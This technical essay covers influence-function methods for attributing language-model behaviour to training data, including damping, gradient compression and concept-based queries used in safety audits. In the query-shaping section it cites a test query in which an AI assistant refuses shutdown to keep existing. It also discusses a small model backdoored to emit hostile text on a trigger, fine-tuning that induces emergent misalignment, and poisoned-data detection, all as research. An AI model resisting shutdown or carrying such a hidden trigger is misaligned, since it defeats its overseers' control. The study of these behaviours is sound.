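A fixed $\lambda$ such as 0.001 does not carry over from one model to another, because the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the gradients. A common default sets each layer's $\lambda$ to 0.1 times that layer's mean eigenvalue. Liu and colleagues used this default for every EK-FAC run in their retraining test, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* uses it for language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

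With the default, multiplying all of a layer's gradients by ten would multiply both its eigenvalues and its damping constant by a hundred, leaving its contribution to the score unchanged. This is useful because with a single damping constant for the whole model, a layer with small gradients would have almost no curvature correction and would contribute little.

However, a few huge eigenvalues can dominate the mean. Suppose a layer has a million directions, of which ten have a curvature of 10,000 and the rest 0.001. The mean is about 0.1, so $\lambda$ is about 0.01, ten times the curvature of an ordinary direction, and the correction treats the ordinary directions as flat. Without the ten large ones, the mean would be 0.001 and $\lambda$ would be 0.0001, a tenth of the ordinary curvature, so the correction would treat the ordinary directions as steep. The layer's effective dimension would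 rise from about 90,000 to 909,000.

The mean also counts directions that no example uses. If half the inputs to a layer are never active, their weights have zero curvature and halve $\lambda$, although they affect no gradient. A median would be less affected by the huge eigenvalues, but it may be close to zero in a layer with far more weights than the data can determine. One could instead choose $\lambda$ to give each layer a specified effective dimension, which would at least make the strength of the correction comparable between models.

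### Damping changes the question

Damping fixes a numerical problem, but it also changes the counterfactual that the score estimates. In the proximal Bregman response function, which raises the loss on one example while holding the model's other predictions steady, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on moving the parameters. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the parameters move only $c/(c+\lambda)$ times as far as they would without the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, they move about 99% as far where the curvature is 100 and 1% as far where it is 0.01.

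One can also think of damping as a limit on training time. $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ weight a direction of curvature $c$ by about $1/c$ if it is steep and by about $\eta T$ if it is very flat. Setting $\lambda=1/(\eta T)$ makes the damped weight, $1/(c+\lambda)$, match at both extremes. If the steps are small, the two weights differ by no more than about 30% in between. A run of 100 steps with a step size of 0.01 would then correspond to a damping constant of 1, and a run a hundred times longer to 0.01.

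This conversion doesn't apply directly to language models, since AdamW rescales its steps and developers vary the learning rate. But it suggests that the best $\lambda$ depends on how long the model trained, while the default doesn't depend on training length. A score with little damping applies to a model trained long enough to converge even in its flattest directions, so it may not be useful for auditing a short fine-tuning run.

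### How damping interacts with compression

Many attribution methods compress gradients with a random projection before correcting for curvature. The choice of $\lambda$ determines how much compression is safe. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* compares the scores computed from projected and full gradients. Without damping, the two scores match for all training gradients only if the projected gradients have at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has nonzero eigenvalues. In a large network, that is usually about the number of training examples, which leaves little room for compression.

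With damping, the required number $m$ depends on the effective dimension instead. For an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough that

$$m\ \ge\ K\,\frac{d_\lambda+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $K$. Directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ drop out of the requirement because $\lambda$ dominates their denominators, with or without the projection. Even a large relative error in their curvature then hardly changes the inverse. The paper also proves that, for Gaussian random projections, no guarantee covering every curvature matrix can need substantially fewer numbers.

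Some methods save memory by projecting a layer's inputs and outputs separately. In the paper's analysis, the number of values these methods need grows faster, with $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many values instead of 4 times as many.

Queries from outside the training data, which audits often use, can add another source of error. If the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher, every training gradient lies in the subspace with nonzero curvature, but the gradient of such a query may lie partly outside it. The outside part contributes nothing to the exact score. A random projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, so it affects the compressed score, and the paper's bound on this error grows as $\lambda$ shrinks.

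The experiments used three image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 images. The projection error started to fall once $m$ was about as large as $d_\lambda$. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was usually highest at an intermediate value of $\lambda$. That value need not minimize the projection error, because stronger damping always makes the influence score easier to compress, even after it has erased useful information about curvature.

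They therefore recommend first choosing $\lambda$ by maximising LDS on a small validation set with a large projection size, then fixing $\lambda$ and increasing $m$ to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension. By this rule, 4,096 numbers would suffice for an effective dimension somewhere between 40 and 400. The multiplier comes from small classifiers, so it may not hold for language models.

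The first step needs retrained models, and retraining takes most of the compute in any LDS test. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Weiyi Wang, Junwei Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to select settings without retraining. Earlier experiments found that a larger projection does not always give better scores. According to *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, ablations in those experiments point to an interaction between projection size and damping. One plausible explanation is that a larger projection preserves more of the flat directions, which then need more damping. If so, testing several projection sizes with a single value of $\lambda$ could make the larger ones look worse than they are.

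### Cutting directions off

Truncation also stops flat directions from dominating, but it gives them a weight of zero, whereas damping still gives them the largest weight but caps it. Suppose a query and another member of its group both have a component of length 10 along a direction with curvature 100. The query also matches one memorised training example along a direction with curvature 0.01, where both have a component of length 2.

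| Score | Group member | Memorised example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 100 | 4 |
| Damping of 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Full inverse | 1 | 400 |
| Truncation below curvature 1 | 1 | 0 |

Damping brings the memorised example to the top, while truncation removes it. Truncation may therefore be preferable for finding readable groups, but it is a poor choice for tracing the source of a leaked passage.

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* concludes that low-curvature directions can be discarded safely once the score is damped, but notes that they were important for predicting retraining in the ASTRA experiments. Part of this disagreement arises because the theory measures error relative to the two gradients' undamped scores with themselves. In the worked example, the memorised example's undamped score with itself is 400, so losing all of its damped score of 4 counts as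 an error of only about 1%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for examples whose gradients lie mainly in low-curvature directions.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* considers which $k$ numbers to store per training example when the queries are still unknown. For each example, it measures the squared error in the damped score for the worst query of a fixed length after half-whitening, then averages over the examples. That query points along the part of the half-whitened training gradient that the compression lost, so the error equals the squared length of that part. Principal component analysis (PCA) without mean subtraction finds the $k$ directions that minimize the average error, so the best linear compression stores the half-whitened gradients' coordinates along those directions.

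If the average of $gg^\top$ over the training gradients equals the curvature matrix, the half-whitened gradients have an average squared size of $c_j/(c_j+\lambda)$ along direction $j$, which is also that direction's term in the effective dimension. This size is largest in the steepest directions, so keeping only those, as Gradient Atoms does, is the best compression. With the five eigenvalues in the first table, keeping the two steepest directions loses 55% of the total squared size at $\lambda=0.01$, 24% at $\lambda=1$ and 2% at $\lambda=100$. Without damping, all directions have the same average size, so no two directions are a better choice than any other two. Truncation therefore approximates the influence score well only when damping has made the flat directions unimportant on average.

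Real gradients use the actual labels and EK-FAC's eigenvectors are imperfect, so the steepest EK-FAC directions are not exactly the best ones. The paper's method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), therefore reduces the gradients in two stages. For the OLMo 2 models, it first half-whitens the gradients and keeps 262,144 EK-FAC directions for each weight matrix. It then uses PCA on the gradients of 10,000 conversations to reduce these to between 256 and 8,192 coordinates. It stores only the sign of each coordinate and, for each weight matrix, one number for the coordinates' typical size. With 2,048 coordinates per matrix, a training gradient of the 32-billion-parameter model shrinks from 62 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes.

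On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 kilobytes per example had a higher LDS than every rival compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. With 384 kilobytes, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC, which needs 162 megabytes. Storing only signs changed EOGP's scores little, and the one-bit and 16-bit scores typically had a correlation of about 0.9. For LoGra, one of the rival methods, the same correlation fell as low as 0.09 with random projections and −0.36 with PCA projections. Half-whitening may explain the difference, since storing only signs loses less information when the coordinates have similar sizes.

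For the larger models, the researchers could only check how well EOGP reproduced the EK-FAC ranking. They justify this by showing that, across 28 configurations on GPT-2, methods that agreed better with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples also tended to have a higher LDS (correlation 0.95).

EOGP minimises an error averaged over training examples, which may not suit an audit. Dropping a direction that matters to one document in 10,000 adds almost nothing to that average, so PCA may discard it. The paper did not test whether the compressed gradients preserve semantic groupings. This would be fairly easy to check, for example by running the dictionary learning of Gradient Atoms on EOGP's coordinates, which retain far more of each gradient than 50 eigenvectors do.

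The order of operations can also matter. In another test on the 7-billion-parameter model, two rival projection methods generally agreed less with EK-FAC when they applied EK-FAC half-whitening before projection than when they estimated the curvature after projection. So a better matrix in the full space does not guarantee a better score after compression.

### Choosing a matrix to suppress something

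A researcher can place the inverse of any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues between two gradients. If the matrix describes the curvature of the training loss, the result estimates a counterfactual. A different matrix can reduce similarities that the researcher considers irrelevant. Bergson offers K-FAC, EK-FAC and the second moment of the gradients as options of a single command, so switching between them is easy but may change what the score means.

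The simplest option is TrackStar's first step, which rescales each gradient entry using the optimiser's records. EleutherAI's *Gradient Preprocessing*, another page of Bergson's documentation, describes this as a diagonal approximation to half-whitening. The rescaling takes little computation, but it treats every weight separately. If two weights always change together, it cannot scale that joint change differently from a change in which they move in opposite directions.

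TrackStar adds a matrix that depends on the queries:

$$M=\alpha M_{\text{train}}+(1-\alpha)M_{\text{query}},$$

where each part is an average of $gg^\top$, one over training examples and the other over queries. Consider three directions that are equally strong in the training data. The first carries the template that all the queries share, the second a fact that some of them ask about, and the third something that almost none of them involve. The last three columns show the weight of each direction under the inverse of each matrix, with $\alpha=0.9$ for the mixed one.

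| Direction | Strength in training data | Strength in queries | Training matrix | Query matrix | Mixed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Fact | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Rare in queries | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

The mixed matrix reduces the template's weight to about a twelfth of the fact's, without giving the third direction the very large weight it has under the query matrix.

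A mixed matrix still corresponds to a counterfactual, though an unusual one. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, $\Delta^\top M_{\text{query}}\Delta$ is approximately the average squared change in the queries' losses. With this term added to the penalty, the counterfactual is how the model would change if its loss on one training example rose while its losses on the other examples, and on the queries as a whole, changed as little as possible. This favours training examples that affect one query without affecting the rest, which suits fact tracing. Because this differs from the effect of deleting a document, one would expect TrackStar to have a lower LDS than a method that estimates that effect. Quirke and colleagues found that TrackStar's LDS was lower than EK-FAC's, but TrackStar's compression could also explain the difference.

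### Removing style to recover content

EleutherAI's *Experiment Walkthroughs* describes a test in which style and content conflict. A language model rewrites statements of fact in the style of Shakespeare or a pirate. Each fact appears in the training data in only one style, with 95% of the facts in Shakespearean English and 5% in pirate talk. The queries present each fact in the opposite style, so a top result that matches the query's style must state the wrong fact.

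The walkthrough predicts that the raw cosine will fail because style dominates the gradients. It then compares several corrections. One uses the second moment of the training gradients, the classic choice for an influence score. Others use the second moment of the query gradients or a mixture of the two, as in TrackStar. A more targeted matrix starts from the difference $d$ between the average gradients of the two styles:

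$$M=dd^\top+\lambda I.$$

Its inverse gives a weight of $1/(\lVert d\rVert^2+\lambda)$ along the style direction and $1/\lambda$ in every other direction. A small $\lambda$ almost removes the average style difference and leaves all other similarities unchanged, while a large $\lambda$ has no effect. Style may differ in more than one direction, so another method takes matched pairs of the same fact in both styles, finds the main directions in which they differ, and removes those before applying the training matrix. Either method would hide the evidence needed to trace where a model had picked up a manner of speaking.

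EleutherAI reports that the best results, by a significant margin, came from combining the training matrix with a change to the query. The change rewrites each query as a plain question and answer and counts only the gradient from the answer. The walkthrough gives no scores, so it is unclear how much the matrix contributed. The result still shows that the classic correction can be part of a method for recovering content, although changing the query contributed something that none of the matrices could alone.

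Its scores also differ from those in most of the other retrieval tests. Bergson applies the whole inverse to the query gradient, leaves the training gradient uncorrected, and takes the cosine of the two. In the two-parameter example that introduced half-whitening, that method gave A and B the same cosine, whereas Bergson's gives B 0.995 and A 0.10. Two papers can therefore use the same matrix and damping, normalise both gradients, and still rank the training examples differently.

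The correction can also concentrate influence on the relevant words within a single document. Liu and colleagues examined which words of a training paragraph most influenced a 410-million-parameter model's prediction that Michael Jordan went to high school in "Wilmington", a fact the paragraph states. The raw dot product assigned the most influence to the word "in" and spread the rest over the whole paragraph. K-FAC and EK-FAC assigned the most to the start of "Wilmington" and almost none to the text after the school's name. In a second example, about what a stingray eats, both corrections again concentrated influence on the relevant phrase. The two examples illustrate the effect but don't test it, and they used a fixed damping constant of 0.001 instead of the usual default.

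### What a damping sweep should report

Measuring both counterfactual accuracy and group retrieval on the same model, for many values of $\lambda$, would test the supposed trade-off directly. The projection experiments measure LDS across values of $\lambda$, but not semantic groupings. In the constructed model of gradient groups, an intermediate value separated the groups better than the full inverse, but this doesn't show whether the same value also predicts retraining best.

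The damping sweep should run from almost no damping to a value so large that the ranking matches raw similarity, in steps of about a factor of ten. Each step should include the effective dimension of every layer, since the same multiple of the mean eigenvalue can give very different effective dimensions in different layers. Any random projection has to be large enough for the smallest $\lambda$, or compression errors will look like an effect of weak damping. Truncation needs its own sweep, because a cut-off discards the flat directions while damping keeps them and gives them the most weight.

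An evaluation should report retrieval results separately for class, task type, topic and surface form, and for common and rare groups, which may favour different amounts of damping. It should report results for both dot products and cosines, and give confidence intervals for LDS. Because LDS depends on sums over half the dataset, a second test should remove the top-ranked examples and retrain.

If LDS and retrieval peak at about the same $\lambda$, there is little trade-off between them for that model and that kind of group. If retrieval peaks at a much larger $\lambda$, getting a more readable list means accepting the lower LDS at that point. Comparing only the default damping with raw gradients could miss either pattern.

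Most of this takes little compute. The LDS retraining results do not depend on $\lambda$, and once EK-FAC's eigenvectors are available, changing $\lambda$ only means dividing by different numbers. For GPT-2, the retraining is already done, because EOGP's LDS reference values come from a public set of results for 100 random halves of a collection of Wikipedia text. The subjects of the articles could serve as topic labels, so a first sweep would need new retraining only for the test that removes the top-ranked examples.

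## How the query shapes what looks influential

The query determines what an influence score measures, while damping, truncation and the choice of matrix change how much each direction counts in the score. The query is usually the loss on one output, which reflects the output's subject, layout and stock phrases as well as the behaviour an auditor wants to explain. A list of influential documents can therefore look superficial because of the query, whichever curvature correction is used.

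### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues ran the same queries on four pretrained models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC with the same damping rule and searching at least 10 million training passages. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or no connection to its meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that were used to "existing under their own authority".

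For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction novel in which the crew of a spaceship are about to abandon its computer, Hal. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. Neither shares many words with the query, but both are about wanting to go on living. Other queries changed in the same way:

| Query | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
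|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade between being helpful and being harmless | A comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom", as the query does | An article on designing objectives for AI agents |
| A joke answer that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada | A post about Nickelback, a band the query mentions | Political satire |
| A word problem about selling clips | A court document about the clips on an elevator | A worked example about average numbers of friends |
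| A binary search with obscure variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | A binary search in Java |

Grosse and colleagues chose these passages as illustrations, and some were not at the very top of their lists. They also filtered out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, so the published lists look more coherent than the unfiltered ones. But the trend also appeared when the shutdown query was translated into Korean and Turkish, where shared words can't explain it. English passages that influenced the original query had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but had more in larger models.

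Simple factual queries were an exception. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information at every model size. A passage can hardly state this fact without using the same words as the query, so the overlap is not a defect here.

A better curvature matrix can't explain the trend, because the largest model used a coarser version of EK-FAC than the others. In the smallest model, correcting for curvature increased the word overlap with the query. Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 passages for the inflation query and searched the top 50 for its keywords. They found keywords in 36 passages with EK-FAC and in 10 with the raw dot product, whose top result was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. EK-FAC's list was more readable, though mostly because its passages shared vocabulary with the query. The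 raw scores were not normalised, so a few passages with very large gradients may partly explain the weaker result.

The order of information in the query also affects which training sentences look influential. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how well the model predicted the name from the description. Training sentences that put the description first had a strong influence on this query. Sentences that put the name first had much less, and deleting the description from them did not change their influence. An audit with this query would miss the name-first sentences, even though a reader would count both versions as sources for the fact.

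### What the loss on one answer measures

The loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the influence score is a sum as well:

$$g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z=\sum_t g_{q,t}^\top H^{-1}g_z,$$

where $g_{q,t}$ is the gradient of the loss on token $t$ of the answer. A training passage can rank first by matching one phrase very closely, even if it has nothing to do with the rest.

Suppose the query is a hostile answer that also discusses the law, and its gradient is 3 along a direction for legal vocabulary and 1 along a direction for hostility. A tax guide has gradient $(3,0)$ and a hostile opinion piece has gradient $(0,3)$. If the curvatures along the two directions are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the tax guide scores $9/c_1$ and the opinion piece scores $3/c_2$. The opinion piece ranks first only if the legal direction has more than three times the curvature of the hostile one, which depends on the model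 and its training data, not on what the auditor wants to know. A query with gradient $(0,1)$ would rank the opinion piece first whatever the curvatures.

Two ways to get closer to such a gradient are to subtract the gradient of a nearly identical wrong answer, as contrastive queries do, and to average the gradients of several answers. If the irrelevant parts of the gradients are independent, averaging five gradients shrinks those parts to about 45% of their original size. That reduction may be too small to matter. In the experiments described next, rankings based on the five most harmful answers worked about as well as rankings based on one.

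### Querying a concept instead

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that using a single test example biases influence scores towards training examples with similar wording, so they replace the loss with a measure of the behaviour itself. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model show that this bias is not inevitable, but Kowal and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where shared wording is more likely to be a problem.

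Their method needs a concept vector $v$, a direction in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. A common way to find one is to take the average activation on answers that show the trait and subtract the average on answers that don't. Chen and colleagues had called such directions persona vectors in 2025, and had used them to pick out fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ on input $x$, the strength of the concept is

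$$f_v(x)=v\cdot a_\ell(x).$$

Concept Influence uses the gradient of this number as the query gradient and leaves the rest of the formula alone:

$$\text{score}(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_q)^\top H^{-1}g_z.$$

The score estimates how much extra weight on training example $z$ would raise the concept's activation on the test input $x_q$. The minus sign is needed because a supporting example raises an activation, whereas it lowers a loss. (Kowal and colleagues drop the sign partway through their derivation, which doesn't affect the argument.)

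A layer's activation doesn't depend on later layers, so those layers contribute nothing to the score. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector comes from layer 20 of 28. Excluding the later layers may account for some of the method's advantage, because upper layers tend to favour passages with similar wording. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the inflation query to the upper third of the network, the top passage was about the Consumer Price Index. With the middle third, it was a list of economic indicators that never mentioned the index. Comparing the method with an ordinary query restricted to the first 20 layers would show how much the concept vector adds.

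### Three cheaper versions

Kowal and colleagues also derive faster scores by simplifying the formula one step at a time. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, on the test input and the training example. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta f_v(x_q)=J_q^\top v$ and $g_z=J_z^\top\nabla_{a}L(z)$. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives

$$-v^\top J_qJ_z^\top\,\nabla_{a}L(z).$$

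The product $J_qJ_z^\top$ describes how a parameter change made for the training example $z$ carries over to the test input. Also replacing this product with the identity leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_aL(z)$, which measures whether training on $z$ pushes the activations on $z$ towards the concept.

To avoid computing gradients at all, Kowal and colleagues assume that this push points from the model's own answer $\hat y$ to the training answer $y$:

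$$v\cdot\big[a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,\hat y)\big].$$

This is Projection Difference, the score that Chen and colleagues had proposed. Leaving out the model's own answer gives Vector Filter, which is $v\cdot a_\ell(x,y)$.

Kowal and colleagues call these first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is generous, because the second replacement removes the test input and the step to activation differences is a plausible assumption with no bound on its error. Vector Filter measures how strongly a training answer expresses the concept, so it can give a high score to an answer the model would have written anyway, even though training on that answer would change little.

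The savings are large. These are the times for scoring 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

Vector Filter is about 20 times as fast as either gradient method, not counting the time needed to compute the EK-FAC matrices. Both shortcuts also run on the original model, so a developer can screen data before any fine-tuning.

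### Retraining on filtered data

To test the four methods, Kowal and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. A language model then scored the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for being "evil" or sycophantic.

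Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the evil score of Qwen2.5-7B on every dataset, and Concept Influence did best. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, training on a selected subset gave an evil score about ten times as high as the full dataset's score of about 1.

The methods that need less compute were less predictable. They beat ordinary influence functions when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being tested, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. It reads only activations, and those for a wrong sum presumably don't resemble those for evil behaviour, even if training on the sum does some harm. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical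 advice. Vector Filter also did well on Llama, although the insecure code had no measurable effect on that model to attribute.

Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function used the same EK-FAC settings and training gradients, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Concept Influence agreed more closely with the two shortcuts, which share its concept vector but use no curvature. By comparison, replacing K-FAC with EK-FAC barely changed Sindlinger and colleagues' rankings, and even dropping the curvature correction made little difference in Paulo and colleagues' filtering test. At least for this kind of fine-tuning data, the query seems to matter more than the curvature matrix.

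Another test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. Vector Filter gave the best result. With the safest 5% of the data by its ranking, the model still scored 67 on the benchmark, and its evil score was 0.8. Training on less data probably accounts for some of that reduction, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, though within the margin of error, and better once the subset exceeded 10% of the data.

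### Adding up influence by theme

Kowal and colleagues group the training examples before looking at them, because people who read only the top few tend to see what they expect and disagree about what the examples have in common. They group them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People can often describe a feature in a few words, such as "legal terms". A feature's influence is the total influence of the training examples that activate it. The autoencoder came from Gemma, a different model from the one under study, so the groups don't depend on how the fine-tuned model represents the text.

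They show the result for one prompt, which asks how to get revenge on someone. After fine-tuning on extreme opinions, Qwen2.5-7B recommended using a weapon from the black market, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. The two queries gave very different features for this answer:

| Query | Most influential features |
|---|---|
| Loss on the answer | Legal terms, tax relief, culinary experiences |
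| "Evil" concept vector | Historical oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality, criticism of society |

The features in the second row drew almost all of their influence from the harmful half of the data. They describe the material that made the model hostile, but they don't explain why it mentioned a weapon in particular. The loss query mainly picked up the legal language surrounding the advice.

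Kowal and colleagues report that the top feature for the concept query had an influence score nearly 2,000 times that of the top feature for the loss query. This ratio means little, because the first score predicts a change in an activation and the second a change in a loss, which have different units.

This list became more readable while the curvature correction stayed the same, so the correction can't have caused the superficial themes. But this is only one prompt, and a query for evil naturally returns evil-looking themes. Retraining is a better check that the themes matter. When Kowal and colleagues removed examples a whole feature at a time, removal guided by the concept query again changed the evil score more than removal guided by the loss query, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The concept query's top 20% of features covered 70% of the training examples,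 compared with about 50% for the loss query. Adding up influence favours features that many examples share, so an auditor could overlook a small harmful group.

It is also unclear how strong the correction was. Kowal and colleagues used a fixed damping constant of 0.001, and if most eigenvalues were far below that, both queries gave results close to raw gradient similarity. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the strength of a correction by computing the cosine between the query gradient before and after it. With an empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 examples, the cosine was 0.987, so the correction barely changed the gradient's direction. The same check on the revenge prompt would show whether its readable themes remained after a substantial correction or a negligible one.

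One can also divide the influence of a single training example among features, as Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, did for language models. They insert the autoencoder into the model, so that the training gradient depends on the activation $r_j$ of each feature. With the sign convention used here, feature $j$ contributes

$$r_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\Big[g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z(r)\Big].$$

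Yao and colleagues extended this to models that take both images and text, using EK-FAC for the curvature. In one test with questions about images, deleting the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of a model's answers, while deleting the 256 most active features changed 8.3%.

They then removed the image from each query and kept the method fixed. The ranking of training examples changed sharply, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.80 across six combinations of model and dataset. The ranking of features was more stable, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. Themes may therefore be a more stable basis for interpreting an audit than individual documents. But the feature rankings ignore whether an influence is positive or negative. If the example rankings keep the sign, part of the contrast may come from examples that switched from supporting an answer to opposing it.

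### Choosing the wrong concept

An auditor has to think of a concept before querying it, but can cluster gradients without guessing one first. Kowal and colleagues tried to find concepts without guessing in a very small model (33 million parameters) trained to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training and used the new ones as concept vectors, without using knowledge of the trigger. With the best set of features, about 96% of the ten highest-ranked examples came from the hostile data, which made up half of the total. The hostile text was unusually easy to separate because it consisted of repeated insults or capital letters among simple children's stories.

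A poor concept vector may be harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose someone builds a hostility vector from answers that are mostly about politics, so that it has a component of 0.8 along hostility and 0.6 along politics. A harmless political example with a strength of 10 along politics scores 6, while a hostile example with a strength of 5 along hostility scores only 4. Political texts would fill the top of the list. The list would look coherent, and a reader might conclude that these texts had made the model hostile.

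Kowal and colleagues did not test a deliberately wrong vector. Their retraining experiments provide some check against a wrong vector for the two traits they studied, because the judge scored the model's written answers without using the concept vector. An auditor who skips the retraining does not have this check.

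## What a better metric means for a safety audit

Auditors want different things from a list of training examples, so the best score for one audit may be the wrong choice for another. Four common tasks each need their own test:

| Task | What counts as success | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data whose removal changes a known behaviour | The retrained model shows the behaviour less often | Remove the flagged examples, retrain and measure |
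| Discovering unknown behaviours | The auditor notices something nobody had asked about | Hit rate on planted behaviours |
| Giving a reviewer evidence | People can judge the examples and agree about them | Precision and reviewer agreement |
| Detecting poisoned examples | Most of them reach a reviewer | Recall at a fixed review budget |

A removal test needs several random seeds, test prompts that weren't used to compute the scores, and a comparison with removing the same number of random examples. A high linear datamodeling score can't replace this test, because that score is based on deleting random halves of the data, which an auditor would not do.

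To measure discovery, a researcher can plant behaviours in a dataset and give the dataset to an auditor who doesn't know what they are. If the researcher plants 20 behaviours and the auditor finds 12 after reading examples from 50 groups, the hit rate is 60%. The researcher has to limit the number of groups, since someone who read the whole dataset would probably find most of the behaviours without any method. Gradient Atoms found replies asking for missing input, but it had no planted behaviours, so nobody can tell how many other behaviours it missed.

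When the aim is to give a reviewer evidence, precision depends on which examples count as relevant, and reviewers may disagree about that. They may also agree by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that two reviewers each mark 90% of a list as relevant and give the same answer on 84% of it. Chance alone would produce agreement on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$, so kappa is only 0.11.

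Poisoned examples are ones that an attacker has inserted to give the model a hidden behaviour. Suppose a million documents include 100 poisoned ones and the reviewer has time to read 1,000. A method that puts 80 of the poisoned documents in the top 1,000 has a recall of 80% at that budget, but the list would be poor evidence to show anyone else because 92% of it is harmless. Bae and colleagues ran a related test by changing 10% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits and ranking each image by its influence on its own loss. The top tenth of the ranking contained about 60% of the wrong labels. Deliberate poison may be harder to find, because an attacker can make it look ordinary.

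### Influential data outside the expected categories

The main argument for judging scores by retraining is that the examples on a readable list may not have caused the behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. Only about 0.2% of these contained phrases telling users that their feelings were valid, but the resulting model used such phrases often. Rosser and Lee ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC and a language model that scored every example against a description of the behaviour. With every method, removing the top 10% failed to make the model use the phrases less often. For the seven behaviours they studied, targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests.

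Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently like an assistant. If so, there is no small set of responsible fine-tuning examples for a metric to find. When a removal test fails, an auditor therefore needs a positive control, a planted behaviour with a known source, to tell whether the score was bad or removing examples can't change the behaviour.

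The opposite can also happen, when influential examples lie outside the categories a person would have searched. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, provide the most thorough test. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they had pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Writing $m$ for the log-probability of the right sentence minus that of the wrong one, their query was the average over many pairs of

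$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

This loss depends most on pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. The researchers ranked every training sentence by its normalised EK-FAC score, set aside those matched by a hand-written filter for the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without these sentences, with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested the models on new pairs.

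For all 15 patterns in all five models, removing the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences selected by BM25 for shared vocabulary also lowered accuracy less than removing the chosen sentences. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing the sentences chosen for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

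For the median pattern, 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences were direct examples. Five patterns had enough direct examples to remove 60,000, and doing so lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences that the filter did not count as direct examples. That comparison favours the influential sentences, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random rather than by influence.

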